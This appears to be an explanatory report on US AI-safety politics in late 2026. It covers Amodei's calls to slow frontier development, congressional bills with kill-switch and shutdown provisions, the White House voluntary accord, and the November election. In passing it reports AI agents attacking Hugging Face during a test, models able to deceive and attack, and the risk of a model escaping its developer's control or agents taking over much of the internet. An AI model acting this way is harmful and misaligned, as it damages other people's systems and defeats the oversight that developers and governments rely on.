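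Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), followed on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that companies had to slow how fast they improved their models, and gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He said this had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

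He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, including to the training process.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He argued that developers would not have known what to do with the time, because the models were too weak for them to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 the models could deceive and attack, so people could study those failures.

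Altman and Musk both backed Amodei the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk's support was weaker than it sounded, because he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding capabilities back would do little to address Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

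### Trump's dismissal and the first responses in Congress

Investors reacted quickly, and AI shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September. That day, Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) describes him as leading the opposition to the company heads. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but was still a prominent adviser, told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The day before, he had told the companies to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that he wanted to hold the companies liable for defective products instead of setting up a system of government approval.

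House Speaker Mike Johnson said legislatures tend to cover things in "red tape and hyper regulation". He suggested that Trump call the company heads to a meeting. The House was about to adjourn until after the November election, and Johnson did not keep members in Washington to work on a bill. Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who had studied machine learning, thought several AI bills had enough support to pass and called the delay "very much a leadership issue".

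Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never known an industry to ask for regulation. Senator Richard Durbin had been similarly impressed by Altman's 2023 hearing, and no law followed it either.

Other members acted without Johnson. House Democrats met privately on 15 September to discuss AI. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined a public forum called the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders complained there that a handful of the world's richest people had made almost all the decisions about AI, according to Common Dreams. He had also arranged a closed briefing for the next day, open to members of both parties. The planned speakers, none of whom runs an AI company, were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

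Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, had already opened an investigation into the attack. He sent Altman 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. He was one of the few legislators that month to ask a company for facts rather than listen to its chief executive's opinions.

### What the bills would require

The main proposals differed most over who could stop a model, and on what grounds:

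| Proposal | Duties on developers | Who could stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Warner and Brian Schatz | Give a new AI Safety Board access at least 45 days before release; have a safety plan; report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if they imminently threaten national security | The board would set enforceable standards |
| Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar (in negotiation) | Show on request that they are taking reasonable precautions | The government, though companies could challenge it in federal court |
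| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Stop training or altering advanced systems until a new department has staff and rules; never build superintelligence | A Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Obey shutdown orders | The secretary of homeland security |
| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and undergo regular outside evaluation | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

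Warner's bill is the most conventional of these. The board, inside the Commerce Department, would examine a product before its public release, much as other agencies examine medicines. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and tests can happen long before the 45-day period begins, so early access to finished models might not have prevented the attack. The bill's reporting rule would probably have covered it, though California's law did not.

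The talks between Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar concerned a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were meeting it. Such a duty can cover new dangers without a change in the law. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which steps are reasonable, and the companies know the most about that.

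Sanders and Casar introduced their bills on 23 and 24 September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Nobody could train or modify such a system until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The president would therefore have some control over the length of the pause through the department's staffing. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Senate version went to the commerce committee, which Cruz chairs.

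Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, propose letting the homeland security secretary order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI product. Senator John Kennedy planned a different "kill switch" measure that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. Each measure depends on the other, because an order is useless if the developer cannot carry it out. The British amendment NC12 had combined the two.

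### 29 September: a blocked bill and a voluntary accord

On the morning of 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill, which did not yet have a number, by unanimous consent. That procedure needs no vote but fails if a single senator objects, and Cruz objected.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives Cruz's reasons. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He spoke of an economic and ideological race with China, and said Congress should not legislate hastily or without involving both parties. He was still working on his own bill with Thune and Klobuchar.

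The complaint about haste was fair, since Warner was asking the Senate to create a regulator without amendments or a recorded vote. Warner can hardly have expected to succeed, but his request made a leading Republican oppose a safety bill in public on the day of the White House lunch. Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies preparing for "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would restrain themselves voluntarily. Andy Kim of New Jersey pointed to the incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks.

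After the lunch, reporters asked Trump why the executives should be trusted to regulate themselves. He replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
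2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers involves the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. Its text states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Signing the accord therefore did not require the companies to drop their requests for legislation or Trump to grant them.

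*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a decision to keep the existing approach. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant step because every major American developer had committed to the same checks.

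The accord's official name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This could confuse later debates. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence in the narrower sense, and a listener used to Trump's meaning might think Sanders wants to ban all AI.

### How the companies' requests compare with the bills

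In September the company heads agreed that governments should do more, but they disagreed about which bill they wanted. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic was sceptical, as were many Democrats and safety groups, who feared the talks would let the industry regulate itself.

In October Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows that the draft would have given the government little power to stop a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, and threaten more than $1 billion of damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce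 Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

Two of these features, a role for judges and limits on state laws, resemble what Cruz had asked for on 29 September. A company that wanted a bill to pass the committee Cruz chaired had good reason to include them, so he may have influenced Anthropic's draft more than Anthropic influenced him. Anthropic may instead have arrived at both features independently.

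Amodei asked for much more on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again rejected a pause but proposed five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and not only when they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
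3. Every frontier developer admits evaluators with employee-like access.
4. A much more capable new model may not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
5. A qualified agency sets thresholds of capability that developers may not pass without matching improvements in safety.

He did not say what those thresholds should be. He wanted federal law to set a minimum and let states demand more, whereas Anthropic's draft from the month before would have overridden state laws. The second principle would also let regulators stop a model for any unacceptable risk, while the draft would have let them do so only if the danger was on the scale of a disaster.

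Charlie Bullock works at LawAI, the legal research group whose analysis helped to defeat the ban on state laws. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he praises the essay but says that the October draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, and that the draft did none of the sensible things Amodei describes. He expects the company to keep opposing strong laws. To test this, he suggests that Congress write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

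None of the bills in the table would enact Amodei's plan. Warner's comes closest on testing before release, but reports of it mention nothing like the waiting period or the embedded evaluators, which were Amodei's first step in September. Sanders and Casar address self-improving AI, but with the kind of pause that Amodei rejects. The Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, as Amodei requested in June, but Anthropic did not trust their talks. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed their own limits around the time of the second essay. Common Dreams considers Amodei's plan more detailed and more explicit about limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

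Some critics think the plan would fail even if Congress passed all of it. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI says that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to its premise that careful work by developers can make the risks very small. If the premise is true, tests and waiting periods are a reasonable way to make developers careful, but if it is false, no amount of auditing will make superintelligence safe to build, and Sanders's answer follows more naturally.

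### Two opposite fears of regulatory capture

Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture since October 2025, when he called its warnings a strategy "based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked Hassabis's proposed body as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China won the race. He thought Amodei was also behind the idea.

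In October Sacks turned to Anthropic's draft. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him asking whether 10²⁵ operations was still the frontier. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for the largest companies, but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His concern about the number was reasonable, because a fixed threshold catches more companies as computing gets cheaper. But Baker Botts notes that the June framework on which Anthropic based its draft also limits coverage to developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. If the bill keeps that condition, it would cover hardly any start-ups.

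Amodei partly replies in his November essay. He would apply the law only to frontier companies, which addresses the complaint that small companies would bear costs meant for large ones. He would not exempt frontier companies from being sued, so he and Sacks agree on liability. His proposal doesn't address an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules. Le Pogam adds that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

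Some people who want much stricter rules also fear capture, but they worry that the regulator would approve too many models rather than, as Sacks fears, too few. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so a regulator that approves models one at a time might let companies carry on "with a stamp of approval".

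Anthropic's October draft fits the second fear better. A company trying to use regulators against its rivals would want regulators to have wide powers, and this draft gave them few. It would mainly have protected large developers, including Anthropic, from state laws and from sudden federal orders like the one in June.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that applies equally to every company would keep Anthropic in front. Amodei can answer that Anthropic has also slowed down alone, by postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, in a race where he says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is better evidence of his sincerity than an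 essay, though he describes such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### What drew Congress into the subject

Amodei's September essay probably did not start the Senate talks. Two days before he published it, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. People familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated them. That may exaggerate the resignation's effect, since senators rarely start and nearly finish a bill within days, but it could well have sped up the talks.

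The clearest sign that the company heads affected a legislator is that Thune, the Senate majority leader, said he spoke to Klobuchar on the evening of 12 September about a "path forward" on the legislation they were already working on. The company heads' words seem to have made the existing talks more urgent for a while, but the bill, which might have appeared within days, was still under negotiation at the end of the month.

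Coxon was not famous, but his warning carried weight because he had just left a leading company over his concerns. He had less obvious reason to exaggerate than a chief executive preparing to sell shares. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, says that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for him. The publicity doesn't make his warning false, but it may help explain how senators heard so quickly about an unknown researcher's resignation.

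The effect of the incidents is harder to separate from that of the company heads' words, because Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for speaking. Comparing June with September helps a little to separate them. Amodei and OpenAI asked for federal rules in June, before the attack was public, and Congress did not treat the matter as urgent. When they asked again in September, after the attack, senators responded with negotiations, an investigation and an attempt to pass a bill in a day. The election was also three months closer by then, so the attack cannot account for the whole change. But Hawley's investigation concerned the attack directly, and Kim cited such incidents when he spoke for Warner's bill. This agrees with message tests by Engagious that summer, in which the story of the attack persuaded people more than the names of Musk, Altman and Amodei did.

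Polls also showed public concern about AI. A Politico poll published on 16 September found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI could destroy humanity one day, and that 48 per cent favoured pausing the development of more advanced models while 31 per cent favoured continuing. An AP-NORC poll that month found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast". Both polls came out during weeks of alarming news, so the warnings may have raised the figures. But members of Congress also heard from voters directly, not just from chief executives. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said that AI was consistently among the top issues, if not the top one, for people he met at home.

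The company heads had more influence on the White House accord than on any bill, since the accord could not have existed without their signatures. But Johnson had publicly suggested the meeting as an alternative to legislation. Amodei later wrote that the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators, though an outside auditor who checks a company's controls does not necessarily have an employee's access. In his November essay, Amodei asked for binding rules because he thought self-regulation was not enough.

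### The election and plans for January

On 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers. That changed the prospects for AI legislation more than the September essays had, because Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor.

Among Democrats, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, and Lieu has promised hearings. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for a Cabinet-level agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause. El-Sayed presents it as a safety agency, but Sacks predicts that it would use its power to approve models to censor opinions. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wants a plan ready on the first day and would consider banning recursive self-improvement, according to CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action*. He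 is also challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats, which gives him a reason to look decisive.

Foster and Lieu have pushed for a House select committee on AI with the power to compel testimony. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was reportedly open to the idea before the election. The obstacle is other Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI, who may not want to share that oversight.

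As of 4 December, Democrats had not settled on a bill. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and kill switches among the leading ideas. Lawmakers still disagreed about whether to override state laws and whether the Senate needs a new committee. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March legislative framework, which covers children's safety, electricity costs and copyright. That might win Trump's support, but neither Coxon nor Amodei had warned about those subjects.

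The companies have begun to set deadlines for their voluntary promises. On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord's signatories had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The new Congress will therefore begin work as the companies start to show whether they can regulate themselves.
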